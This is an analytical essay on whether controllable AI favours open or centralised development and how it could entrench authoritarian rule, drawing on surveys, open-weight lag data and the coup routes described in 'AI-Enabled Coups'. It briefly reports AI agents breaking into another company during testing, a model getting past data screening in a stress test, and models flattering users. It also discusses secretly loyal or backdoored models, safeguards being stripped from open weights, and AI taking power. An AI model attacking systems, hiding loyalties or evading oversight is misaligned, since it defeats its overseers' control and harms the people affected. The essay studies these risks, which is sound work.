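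## Why easy alignment is said to favour open and decentralised AI

A machine that reliably obeys its owner makes the owner more powerful, so Quintin Pope still sees a danger in AI, even though he has argued that it will be easy to control. He warned in 2023 that governments, companies and wealthy individuals would eventually be able to buy loyal intelligence directly. For now, even the richest have to hire people, who think for themselves and can refuse or resign. Rich and poor people are about equally intelligent, and Pope thinks free societies depend on this.

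His warning is the first half of a longer argument that ends in a policy:

1. AI obeys whoever trains it.
2. Building the best AI favours rich, central actors.
3. Obedient AI therefore multiplies those actors' power.
4. Wide access to capable AI offsets this.
5. Governments should therefore protect wide access.

Two other writers argue for access. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, opposed the licensing of AI development in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in a personal capacity for a decentralised future in *All Watched Over* (2026).

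### Which steps need easy alignment

The claim that AI obeys whoever trains it amounts to saying that alignment is easy. Someone who thinks alignment is hard will reject it, and will expect a superintelligence to compete with the company that built it instead of obeying it. The claim that rich actors have the advantage is about costs, so it could be true whether alignment is easy or hard.

The claim about multiplied power depends on both of these. If AI did not obey, power could still become concentrated, but in the AI. Barak sees both outcomes as versions of the same danger. He worries about a few companies or governments controlling AI, and also about a kindly AI that looks after people as parents do their children, which he considers close to a benevolent dictator.

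Wide access to AI offsets concentrated power only if the AI obeys the people who receive it. It is safe only if developers who are less careful and less well funded than today's leaders can also align their systems. Pope and Belrose defended a weaker claim, about what developers can do with full control over data, rewards and experiments, not what a developer in a hurry will do. Even if alignment is easy for anyone who tries, it could still go wrong often if many people don't try.

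The case for open and decentralised AI does not strictly depend on alignment being easy. Howard makes this case while accepting that AI might become powerful enough to threaten everyone. He argues that restrictions would make such a technology more dangerous, because only a few companies, and anyone who stole it from them, would have the full version.

Pope's own proposals are more modest than a general defence of open AI. He wants governments to prevent extreme and lasting gaps between the AI available to the public and the AI available to the wealthy, political elites and security services. He would ban governments from using AI for mass censorship. He would also give people a right to refuse simulation, so that nobody could model a particular person to find out what would manipulate them. He does not propose publishing the weights of the best models.

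### Whether frontier AI will stay in a few hands

Pope expects concentration because AI improves with larger models, longer training and more computing power, which makes money one of the greatest advantages in building very capable AI. Howard adds that a company with full access to a strong model can use it to build the next one faster than outsiders can. Barak compares today's AI to the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which many people on the left hated as part of the military-industrial complex. Hobbyists in the 1970s hoped that small, cheap machines would replace mainframes, and the personal computer followed, but AI is moving into ever larger data centres.

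Pope also sees a strong force in the opposite direction, because running a model costs far less than training it. Once an AI has learned a skill, the developer can cheaply offer that skill to many more people, so employing most of the world's best lawyers or programmers would be less of an advantage. Pope therefore thinks that long-lasting rules on who may use the best AI are among the most dangerous.

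The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts whether the ability to build frontier AI would remain concentrated in 2035 or spread. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports that 46% expected it to remain concentrated and 54% expected it to spread. CFR received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. In the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents placed a slider between "2-3 actors capable of building frontier systems" and "dozens of actors with independent frontier development capacity".

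Only 10% of respondents put the slider near the middle, so the result reflects a split between two camps rather than mild uncertainty. In a shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the camps disagree about technology. One expects progress to keep requiring more data and computing power, which would keep frontier AI expensive, while the other expects new methods or chips to make it cheap.

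Expectations also varied with age. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. About 57% of all respondents aged 35 to 64 expected it, so the overall majority for diffusion comes from the oldest group. Only 17% of those who gave their profession worked in AI or computer science research. The survey is therefore weak evidence about where the technology is heading, but it shows that well-informed people don't treat concentration as a settled fact.

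Even if the more optimistic answer is right and dozens of states and companies have their own frontier AI, almost all of humanity would still be left without that power. When Brandt and Segal asked which non-state actors would gain the most leverage from AI, nearly 70% of respondents chose frontier laboratories and large technology companies.

### How far open-weight models trail

People who cannot build a frontier model may still be able to download one, so it matters how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's measurements of this delay since 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) combines 17 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability.

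| Source and date | What it measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
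| Same source | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |

The longer delay on private benchmarks is probably closer to the truth, because the questions in public tests are on the internet and developers can prepare a model for them, deliberately or by accident. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the gap on hacking had narrowed since 2025, when it was between 6 and 10 months. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the overall gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

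A gap measured in months can also understate the difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but found it significantly less capable than the best closed American models. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves, such as the research model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

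A delay of four to ten months is short by most industries' standards, which counts against the fear that a few companies will keep powerful AI for themselves. But if AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could be a much bigger advantage than it is today. The supply of open weights is also concentrated. The strongest recent ones come from a handful of Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and any of them could decide not to publish its next model. Barak, who wants a more decentralised future, complains that the United States is falling behind on open weights.

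### What people mean by open AI

People who call for open AI may mean cheap access through a service, open weights, open research or many competing developers. A country could have any of these without the others.

A company that sells cheap access to its model through a service such as ChatGPT spreads the benefits of AI while keeping control of the model. It can watch for misuse and fix faults, but it can also raise the price, censor answers or cut people off. Howard thinks that such a service gives customers only limited access to the full model, and that people inside the company will always have far more power than its customers.

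Open weights remove the company's hold over its customers. AISI notes that users can run a model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Outsiders can also study the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

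Open research means publishing methods, tests and results. A company can do this while keeping its weights secret, or it can publish weights and say little about how it made and tested the model. Casper and colleagues, who include staff of AISI and Hugging Face, argue that a proper science of managing these risks needs openness about research and evaluations as well as weights. Published research spreads abilities more slowly than published weights do, because readers still need chips and engineers to use it.

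Many competing developers would give customers a choice and prevent any one company from setting the terms. The CFR survey asked about this kind of diffusion. Such diffusion doesn't require any openness, since dozens of companies could all keep their weights private. Competition may also push them to cut corners on safety.

The kind of openness that would help depends on the threat. Rival services are probably enough against a company that overcharges. They would be little help against a government that can order every company in the country to cut off its opponents, whereas weights that people have already downloaded would be much more useful. However, no kind of openness makes people equal. Open weights give everyone the same quality of machine intelligence, but an organisation with a thousand times as many chips can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same free model. Pope's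 original worry was about what money can buy, so this inequality matters to his argument.

Developers also have options between secrecy and full release. Casper and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer gives a growing number of people access to a model and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. The developer therefore has some evidence of how people use the model before taking a step that can't be reversed.

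### Regulation can concentrate power or spread it

Pope warns against using this argument to oppose all regulation of AI. He argues that a pause would very likely spread power if it applied equally to all the leading laboratories, because others could catch up, but would probably concentrate power if it applied to only half of them, because the other half would pull further ahead. He guesses that slowing the improvement of chips would also spread power, since large organisations benefit most from having more chips. Regulation may even reduce centralisation on average, because the countries that lead in AI tend to be the most worried about it and so may regulate it most strictly. He makes an exception for China, which is both advanced in AI and optimistic about it.

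Pope fears giving officials discretion over how AI is used. If a government panel had to approve each new use of AI, judging whether its purpose was appropriate or whether it would eliminate too many jobs, whoever controlled the panel could veto anything they disliked. Political factions would therefore fight to control it. The panel would also have a reason never to admit that anyone had solved alignment. Pope would let such a body decide only on narrow safety grounds, using measures that are as objective as possible.

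Howard objects to the licences for developing AI that the 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* had proposed. He argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool such as a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator that insists on safety therefore has to keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. The staff of a few licensed companies would still have the full version, and everyone who wanted power would try to steal it, join those companies or capture the licensing board. Howard would instead regulate what people do with AI, especially in high-risk fields such as medicine. He would also require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose the connection.

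Howard is right that no test can guarantee safety, but a licence could instead require a developer to pass particular tests, much as Pope's narrower panel would. Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This is hard to reconcile with the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company while OpenAI was only testing them. He could reply that testing is a kind of use, but regulators would then have to oversee what happens inside laboratories, which is close to the regulation of development that he opposes.

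Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would concentrate power. Some countries would refuse to join, and the least careful researchers would go to work for laboratories there, perhaps remotely. Chips would also keep improving during the pause. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years. Developers could use all the added computing power as soon as the pause ended, and AI might then improve so suddenly that one or a few systems gained immense power before anyone could correct their faults. A worldwide pause would avoid some of these problems, but Belrose thinks enforcing it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

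Pope expects a pause applied equally to spread power, while Belrose expects a realistic pause to concentrate it. Both could be right, because smaller developers could catch up during the pause and whoever owned the most chips could leap ahead when it ended. The result would depend on how many countries joined, how long the pause lasted and whether governments lifted it gradually. Belrose doubts that governments would end it carefully and thinks that even a gradual end would solve only part of the problem.

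Barak's general principle is that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he counts the AI itself as a party. He accepts that the dangers are real, but so were the Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and the terrorists the US National Security Agency faced before Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. He thinks people gave up too much freedom for safety in both cases. He wants society to invest in safeguards while checking how large each risk is and how well each safeguard works.

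### Whether safeguards survive in open-weight models

Casper and colleagues conclude that users can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough effort, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. Defences that look strong in their inventors' tests are often much weaker when other researchers attack them. The defences that resist attack longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. When AISI tested the hacking skills of recent open-weight models, the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests.

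Thousands of modified text models without safeguards are already available online, and altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer that discovers a problem in an open-weight model after release can do little about it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

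The most durable protection so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of a broad field, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons, and that later changes do not easily reverse the effect. It works much less well for general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt to use it on gpt-oss failed. Nobody yet knows whether it can work in fields such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model not trained on a subject may still be able to use information about it that someone provides.

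Few developers test how their models behave after others alter them. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing a deliberately misaligned or otherwise harmful version before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes such worst-case tests a priority. It also calls for tools that trace harmful models to their origin, because prevention alone will not be enough once the weights are public.

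These findings support the claim that AI obeys whoever trains it. Pope attributed jailbreaks to a model's usual tendency to follow whoever controlled it most recently. With open weights, that is the last person to retrain the copy. If AI is easy to control, the next owner can easily control it too, so a stronger argument for easy alignment gives us less reason to expect a careful developer's safeguards to last after release.

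Most of this evidence is about misuse. But some protections against loss of control are also separate from the weights, such as the instructions and software that made OpenAI's research model much less likely to attack the systems around it. Someone who downloads a similar model can run it without them.

### When one failure among many is enough

The main objection to decentralised AI is that safety would depend on the least careful person who has it. Byrnes points out that some people would not use a solution to alignment even if it were easy, and that a few already want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. Seth Herd, a commenter on Byrnes's essay, adds that if many people had powerful AI, someone would make a serious mistake or use it destructively, "probably rather quickly".

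The overall risk depends on how many actors have highly capable AI. Suppose that each actor independently has a 2% chance of a serious failure, whether through loss of control or deliberate destruction. The chance that at least one fails is then about 10% with five actors (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 98% with 200 (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). To keep the overall risk at 10% with 200 actors, each one's risk would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%.

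The 2% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be higher or lower. New actors might be more careless than today's leading laboratories, or they might have too little computing power to do much damage. Their failures may also not be independent. If all 200 ran copies of the same published model, a hidden fault could affect every copy. Failures would then tend to happen together, which makes it more likely that none happen but makes any that do happen much larger.

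Defenders of open AI reply that a serious failure need not become a catastrophe, because everyone else has AI too. Howard expects most people to use AI to create and protect, and he would rather have the world's security researchers working with full access than a few people at one company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports, for example, that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

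The same calculation can include this reply. The table adds the chance that a failure escalates into a catastrophe because nobody contains it.

| Independent actors, each with a 2% chance of failure | At least one serious failure | Catastrophe if 10% of failures escalate | Catastrophe if 1% of failures escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 35 | 51% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% | 4% |

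This calculation can favour openness. If half of all failures escalated in a world of five actors, because nobody else had the means to respond, the chance of catastrophe would be about 5%. A world of 200 well-defended actors in which only 1% of failures escalated would be slightly safer. But because there are 40 times as many actors, wide access has to make escalation about 40 times less likely to match the safety of the smaller group. The calculation leaves out the danger that the five actors use obedient AI to seize power, which is the main reason for wanting wide access.

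The dispute therefore depends largely on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI, and the answer may differ between fields. The AI policy commentator Papadatos told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. A test that Epoch AI published in October 2026 supports this concern. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release. Finding a flaw first does not help a defender much if publishing the repair shows attackers where the flaw is. Faster updates would reduce this problem for browsers, but the human immune system cannot be updated like software, so a failure involving a biological virus would be much harder to contain.

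We could check some of this as AI spreads. The case for openness would be stronger if defenders with open-weight models regularly stopped attacks, if the time between finding a flaw and protecting users fell faster than the time attackers need to exploit it, and if failures stayed small as the number of capable actors grew. The case would be weaker if attackers kept exploiting flaws before users were protected, or if individual failures became harder to repair.

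AISI describes the delay between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before everyone else gets similar abilities. This suggests a compromise in which a few organisations get each new ability first and the public gets it some months later. The compromise works only if those organisations use their lead for defence and then give it up, so people who want the delay have to trust them to do so. Giving everyone access at the same time would remove the preparation time.

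A serious accident could lead governments to choose between open and centralised AI before the evidence is clear. More than 60% of the experts in Brandt and Segal's survey said that an accident affecting national security or public safety would concentrate AI in fewer hands. If wide access led to such an accident, governments might impose the central control that supporters of wide access most wanted to avoid.

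## How controllable AI could entrench authoritarian rule

A government that took central control of AI could gain a workforce that never refuses an order, which no ruler has ever had. Dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers to arrest protesters, read letters and run power stations, and these people can refuse, stall or leak information. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take over the government, but key units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

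People often obey anyway. Iranian authorities killed thousands of people during protests in January 2026 and imprisoned around 50,000, as Vesteinsson (2026) reports in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, a survey by the democracy organisation Freedom House. But a ruler who depends on people has to keep paying or frightening them, and can't be sure they will obey next time. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh routinely cut off the internet during opposition rallies, but a mass uprising removed her in 2024.

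AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would end that uncertainty, so reducing the risk of losing control of AI can increase the risk that people use it to seize power.

However, developers who can train AI to obey can also train it to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Machines that always refused to fire on a crowd would be a better safeguard than frightened conscripts. But a ruler who controls the training can remove the refusals, so the outcome depends on who chooses which orders the AI will refuse.

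### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think a small group, or a single person, could use highly capable AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways this could happen.

The most open route is to replace people with AI loyal to one leader. A head of state or general could begin for ordinary reasons, since machines may be cheaper and faster than soldiers and rival countries are adopting them too. Someone then has to decide whose orders the machines follow, and the simplest choice is the person at the top of the chain of command. Military law relies on soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders, but a machine will refuse only if someone has trained it to. Once machines do enough of the work, the leader can order them to close the parliament, and too few people remain in the ranks to stop it.

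Every step before the last could be legal and public. This makes the route easier to block than the others, because legislators, judges and officers would have years to object. They could insist that military AI refuse illegal orders, and Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. The danger is that each purchase looks reasonable on its own and nobody considers their combined effect.

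Hidden loyalties would give much less warning. Someone with enough influence inside an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in every test. The government would buy the model, install it in military systems and discover the loyalty only when the coup began. The loyalty would only need to reach part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside. If AI systems also did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on without further human help.

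This is technically similar to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides a goal of its own, except that here a person plants the goal. Pope doubted that deceptive alignment would arise by itself, because neural networks tend to learn the shortest chain of computation that does the job. His argument offers little reassurance if someone deliberately trains the model for a job that requires the secret goal. Claude eventually got past the data screening in Anthropic's stress test, which suggests that colleagues could miss such sabotage. But the saboteur would also have to avoid suspicion from everyone who handles the data, the code and the tests, which is harder in a company with good internal security.

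The leaders of an AI project, or the officials who oversee it, could keep to themselves a model that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or designing weapons. They would not need an AI army or an AI with hidden loyalties at the start. The chips that trained the model could then run a very large number of copies, all working on one person's plans. If the copies also sped up AI research, the project's lead over everyone else would grow.

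In the Hugging Face incident, a company took days to notice that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company. A company might also fail to notice agents working for one of its executives. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to write rules against such misuse, enforce them on their own leaders and check models for hidden loyalties.

No one has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, and all three routes require AI that can do far more without people than today's systems can. They also require the AI to hand over the power it seizes. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* accepts that it would be a sign that alignment worked if AI took over a country and gave it to the person who had asked, but argues that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the means of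 seizing a country, and could not easily have people supervise it at the same time. People who fear only that AI will take power for itself therefore still have a reason to prevent coups by people who use AI.

### Surveillance of a whole population

A ruler who already holds power may find surveillance more useful than a coup. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that rate China would need nearly eight million. Most governments have never been able to pay enough staff to read everything their people write.

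Pope pointed out in 2023 that AI removes this limit. In an unfree country, he wrote, the government could have AI monitor everyone's communications and decide who should go to prison. Through phones, it could also monitor much of what people say aloud. He thought GPT-4 could already recognise forbidden opinions, and that the main obstacles were collecting so much data and building the infrastructure to process it.

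A rough calculation supports him on cost. Suppose a small model can read a million words for 10 cents. Reading 10,000 words a day from each of 100 million people would then cost $100,000 a day, or about $37 million a year, which almost any government could pay. Errors would be a bigger problem. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, the police would have 100,000 innocent people to investigate. A state with independent courts couldn't police people this way, but a dictator might not mind arresting the wrong people, and could use more AI to investigate those flagged.

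China has already collected much of the data. In 2022 the authorities visited people at home who had protested against Covid-19 lockdowns, including some who had covered their faces and never met the police. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that officials now want AI to combine this data and act on it quickly. In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 model to its "City Brain", a system that links urban data with public security. A county police bureau in Gansu announced that its own DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements. The prison administration in Fujian uses DeepSeek to map prisoners' backgrounds, communications and assessed risks, predict their behaviour and decide how to manage them.

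Some of these claims come from officials and suppliers who have a reason to exaggerate, and Ryan and colleagues judge that language models are still at a fairly early stage of use in the city systems. AI is further along in censorship, where it now scans and deletes most banned material within seconds, but more than 100 job advertisements for censors show that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement. China therefore still relies on people who could refuse to cooperate, though it needs fewer of them and gives each of them less to decide.

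Democracies have AI surveillance tools too. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to sift enormous amounts of public and private data, and that they can probably map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. They do this almost entirely in secret, so outsiders have to infer much of it. In the United States, agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers without the warrant they would need to demand it. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful tool it could use against Americans.

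Patel argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models are eroding the rules meant to protect Americans when agencies collect foreign intelligence. Much of that protection used to come from a shortage of analysts. An agency that holds a billion messages but can read only a few thousand has to choose its targets, and legal rules can govern the choice.

There is also evidence of political use. Vesteinsson reports extensive federal surveillance of online activists who opposed immigration agents in Minnesota, and the prosecution of online journalists who covered the protests. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, accuses the Trump administration of letting companies such as Palantir gather Americans' data into vast government databases. Epstein works for the American Civil Liberties Union of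 Massachusetts, which is campaigning for a privacy law, and "police state" is a campaigner's phrase. Americans can still publish such accusations and sue the government. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes a hypothetical in which the FBI uses hundreds of AI personas to infiltrate protesters' private chats, but notes that agencies can already legally buy the data to connect an anonymous account to a real name.

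For free countries, Pope worried more about manipulation. An attacker could train a model to imitate how a particular person's beliefs change, test many sequences of messages on it, and send the person the one that worked best. He doubted that any language model in 2023 imitated human learning well enough for this, but he thought the only reason was that developers had not been trying to build one that did.

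### How likely experts think it is

The May–June 2026 round of LEAP asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. The question uses the Democracy Index, in which the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, scores each country out of 10 on matters such as elections, the functioning of government, political culture and civil liberties. According to the Independent's *Only 25 countries in the world are fully functioning democracies*, a score above 8 makes a country a full democracy, 6 to 8 a flawed democracy, 4 to 6 a hybrid regime, and below 4 an authoritarian regime.

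Two of the ten, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. The other eight are today's largest democracies: the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without assuming anything about the speed of AI progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies will have become authoritarian, which would bring the total to at least four, and a 5% chance that the total will be five or more.

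The unconditional forecast is what the experts expect to happen, while the 25% is the chance of something unusually bad if AI progress is fast. An expert could expect the total to stay at two even with rapid progress and still give a 25% chance that it will reach four. The two forecasts therefore don't show that fast progress raises the risk from nothing to 25%.

The 25% is nevertheless high. If the eight democracies faced equal and independent risks, each would need about a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian by 2040 to produce it. The chance of three or more becoming authoritarian would then be about 6%, close to the panel's estimate of 5%. The risks actually differ between countries, and they would probably rise together if AI was the cause.

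Recent history makes 12% look too high. In 2025 only seven of the index's 167 countries changed category, and Democracy Without Borders reports that only Angola became authoritarian. The EIU (2026) says full democracies are remarkably stable. It treats the United States as a glaring exception to the year's stability because the country's score fell by 0.2 points. But the Pew Research Center gives the new score as 7.65, so the United States would have to lose more than 3.6 points to count as authoritarian, which would take until about 2043 at the 2025 rate.

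Another index, from the V-Dem Institute (2026) at the University of Gothenburg, is less reassuring. It counts Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that are becoming more autocratic, though that doesn't mean they are already autocracies. Experts who gave higher estimates in LEAP argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression and make a wider range of political outcomes possible. If they are right, past rates of change are a poor guide, because every democracy in the record had a government that needed people to carry out its orders. The 25% estimate also assumes rapid AI progress by 2030, so it isn't the panel's overall estimate.

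### Whether safety rules lead to authoritarian rule

Some critics think that AI safety policy can itself lead to tyranny. Brian Chau argued this in *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, published in From the New World as a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that Howard also criticised. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that AI can develop unexpected abilities, that deployed models are hard to keep safe and that models spread easily. Chau sees these as hostile descriptions of people's freedom to invent, improve and share. He argues that the proposed rules would put AI companies under government control and protect the largest ones from competition. Officials could then, he argues, use the companies to censor or attack individuals, as he believes they have done with social media.

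Chau concedes that the plan targets AI and chip companies and would leave ordinary users alone. He also calls it less dangerous than proposals to police what AI produces, since nobody can tell AI output from people's own writing and art. His evidence therefore falls far short of the totalitarianism in his title. The plan would license only a few companies, and he supports the larger claim mostly with comparisons to other areas of policy. But these comparisons have some force for AI, because a government that decides who may build the strongest systems has only a few companies to control.

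China is an example of how approval rules for AI can become a tool of censorship. Developers there must register their algorithms and pass government security assessments before they release a model to the public. Ryan and colleagues report that a national standard requires developers to reject any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable information" and to test models on at least 2,000 questions. Officials call this AI safety, though it covers material that "harms the national image". However, the Communist Party controlled the courts and the press long before it regulated AI, so the rules are better evidence of how an authoritarian state uses regulation than of how a state becomes authoritarian.

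Narrower rules have also led to abuse in countries that hold competitive elections. India's February 2026 law on labelling AI-generated content also gave platforms 3 hours, down from 36, to remove material flagged by the authorities. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, the authorities used a law on AI impersonation to detain two online journalists. According to Vesteinsson, this was apparently because they had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. Officials can easily use both laws against critics because they regulate what people publish. A rule requiring developers to test whether their models can build a weapon is much harder to use in this way.

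Monitoring computing power carries a different risk. For now, it only needs to cover large data centres and their owners, because only those companies can train a frontier model. But training a model of any given ability gets cheaper each year, and the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects open models on consumer hardware to eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today. A government determined to prevent every dangerous use would then have to monitor private computers. Belrose's fear of tyranny is most plausible in that case, and it applies mainly to a permanent ban on dangerous AI. Rules meant to allow a few years to build defences wouldn't need such extensive monitoring.

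Leicht (2026), in *Locked Down*, is more worried about governments controlling AI without laws. He thinks governments will inevitably try to control a technology that threatens their monopoly on violence, and that the United States has started with informal pressure. By his account, officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to its strongest hacking model and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. On 12 June 2026, they also imposed export controls that barred every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, which led to Fable 5 being taken off the market. Leicht notes that officials often partly reverse such moves but usually leave some part in place.

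He expects secrecy to make the control harder to undo. An executive order has the National Security Agency decide which models are a matter of national security, and the government plans to classify those decisions. Once the important facts are secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make policy, and nobody outside can check whether that is true. In a crisis, the government could use existing laws on arms exports and defence production to turn a private AI company into something close to a government body.

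Such a lockdown could last because AI, unlike the printing press, can help to enforce limits on its own spread. A government with the best AI could use it to track chips, watch rival developers and stay ahead of them. The government would be following the exclusive-access route described earlier, with national security as the reason for each step.

Leicht wants Congress to pass an AI law soon, because laws written in a panic, such as the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, tend to give the executive more power. He would keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers and support independent evaluators like METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. He also likes the idea of a body that could demand evidence after an accident but not regulate, like the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Chau and Leicht both fear officials with unchecked power over AI, but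 Chau would prevent this by rejecting regulation, while Leicht wants laws that limit officials too.

The history of other dangerous technologies mostly supports Leicht. Democracies have certified aircraft, approved medicines and licensed nuclear power stations for decades without becoming dictatorships. Regulators can be slow, and companies sometimes capture them, but courts can overrule them and voters can replace the politicians who appoint them. Secrecy and state monopoly have a more troubling record. The United States treated nuclear weapons this way, and the president alone can now order their use. American democracy survived, but nuclear weapons can't read citizens' messages or replace disobedient officials, and AI could do both. The record is therefore good evidence that governments can safely license and inspect AI developers, but weak evidence that they can safely keep the strongest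 AI to themselves.

Weak regulation can also help a would-be authoritarian. Privacy International finds that the British government exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules. Repealing the rules for companies would not place any new limits on those agencies.

### Whether openness helps

Wide access to AI is supposed to protect people from this kind of concentrated power. How much it would help depends on how a ruler uses AI to keep control, because a ruler also has data and chips and can arrest people.

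| Danger | What open weights would change | What they would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Outsiders could build similar AI, but the leader could also download a model and train out its refusals | Command of the army and police |
| Hidden loyalties | Researchers could examine the published model | Military versions that nobody outside can inspect |
| Exclusive access | The lead over the public would shrink to months if developers published their best models | Models that companies or agencies keep secret, and the chips to run them |
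| Mass surveillance | People could study the tools, and police everywhere could use them | The state's cameras, records and prisons |

Openness helps most when the danger is that one group has exclusive access to AI. A company's executives would find it harder to dominate a country whose other companies, courts and newspapers had AI nearly as good. Open weights also protect people who might lose access to an online AI service. Iran cut off most of its population from the internet for about 88 days in 2026, and a model already on someone's laptop would have kept working.

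But the police can download the same model. Chinese agencies adopted DeepSeek in early 2025, within weeks of the release of R1, and they didn't need an American company's permission. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, though, so the government could have obtained its models even without a public release. Ryan and colleagues found that when commercial models proved too weak in Uyghur and Tibetan, the Chinese state paid for better ones to monitor those languages. Open weights probably make more difference to poorer autocracies that can't build their own models. Publishing weights also removes a possible check, because a company can't refuse to serve a secret police force that can run the model itself.

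Computing power would also remain unequal. A government with 100,000 chips could have AI read a whole country's messages, while an opposition group with ten could use the same model to write speeches and check its own security. Giving both sides a better model might widen the gap, because the government has far more data to use it on. Encryption, limits on buying personal data and courts that can punish illegal searches would protect the group more directly.

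Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several independent institutions, which could break up a monopoly on AI without publishing the weights. A legislature or court could then use AI as capable as the leader's to examine what the leader was doing, and police forces abroad would not get a copy. But the government might control the data centre these institutions all relied on, so they would also need computing power that it could not switch off.

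## How a person's estimate changes the policy that looks best

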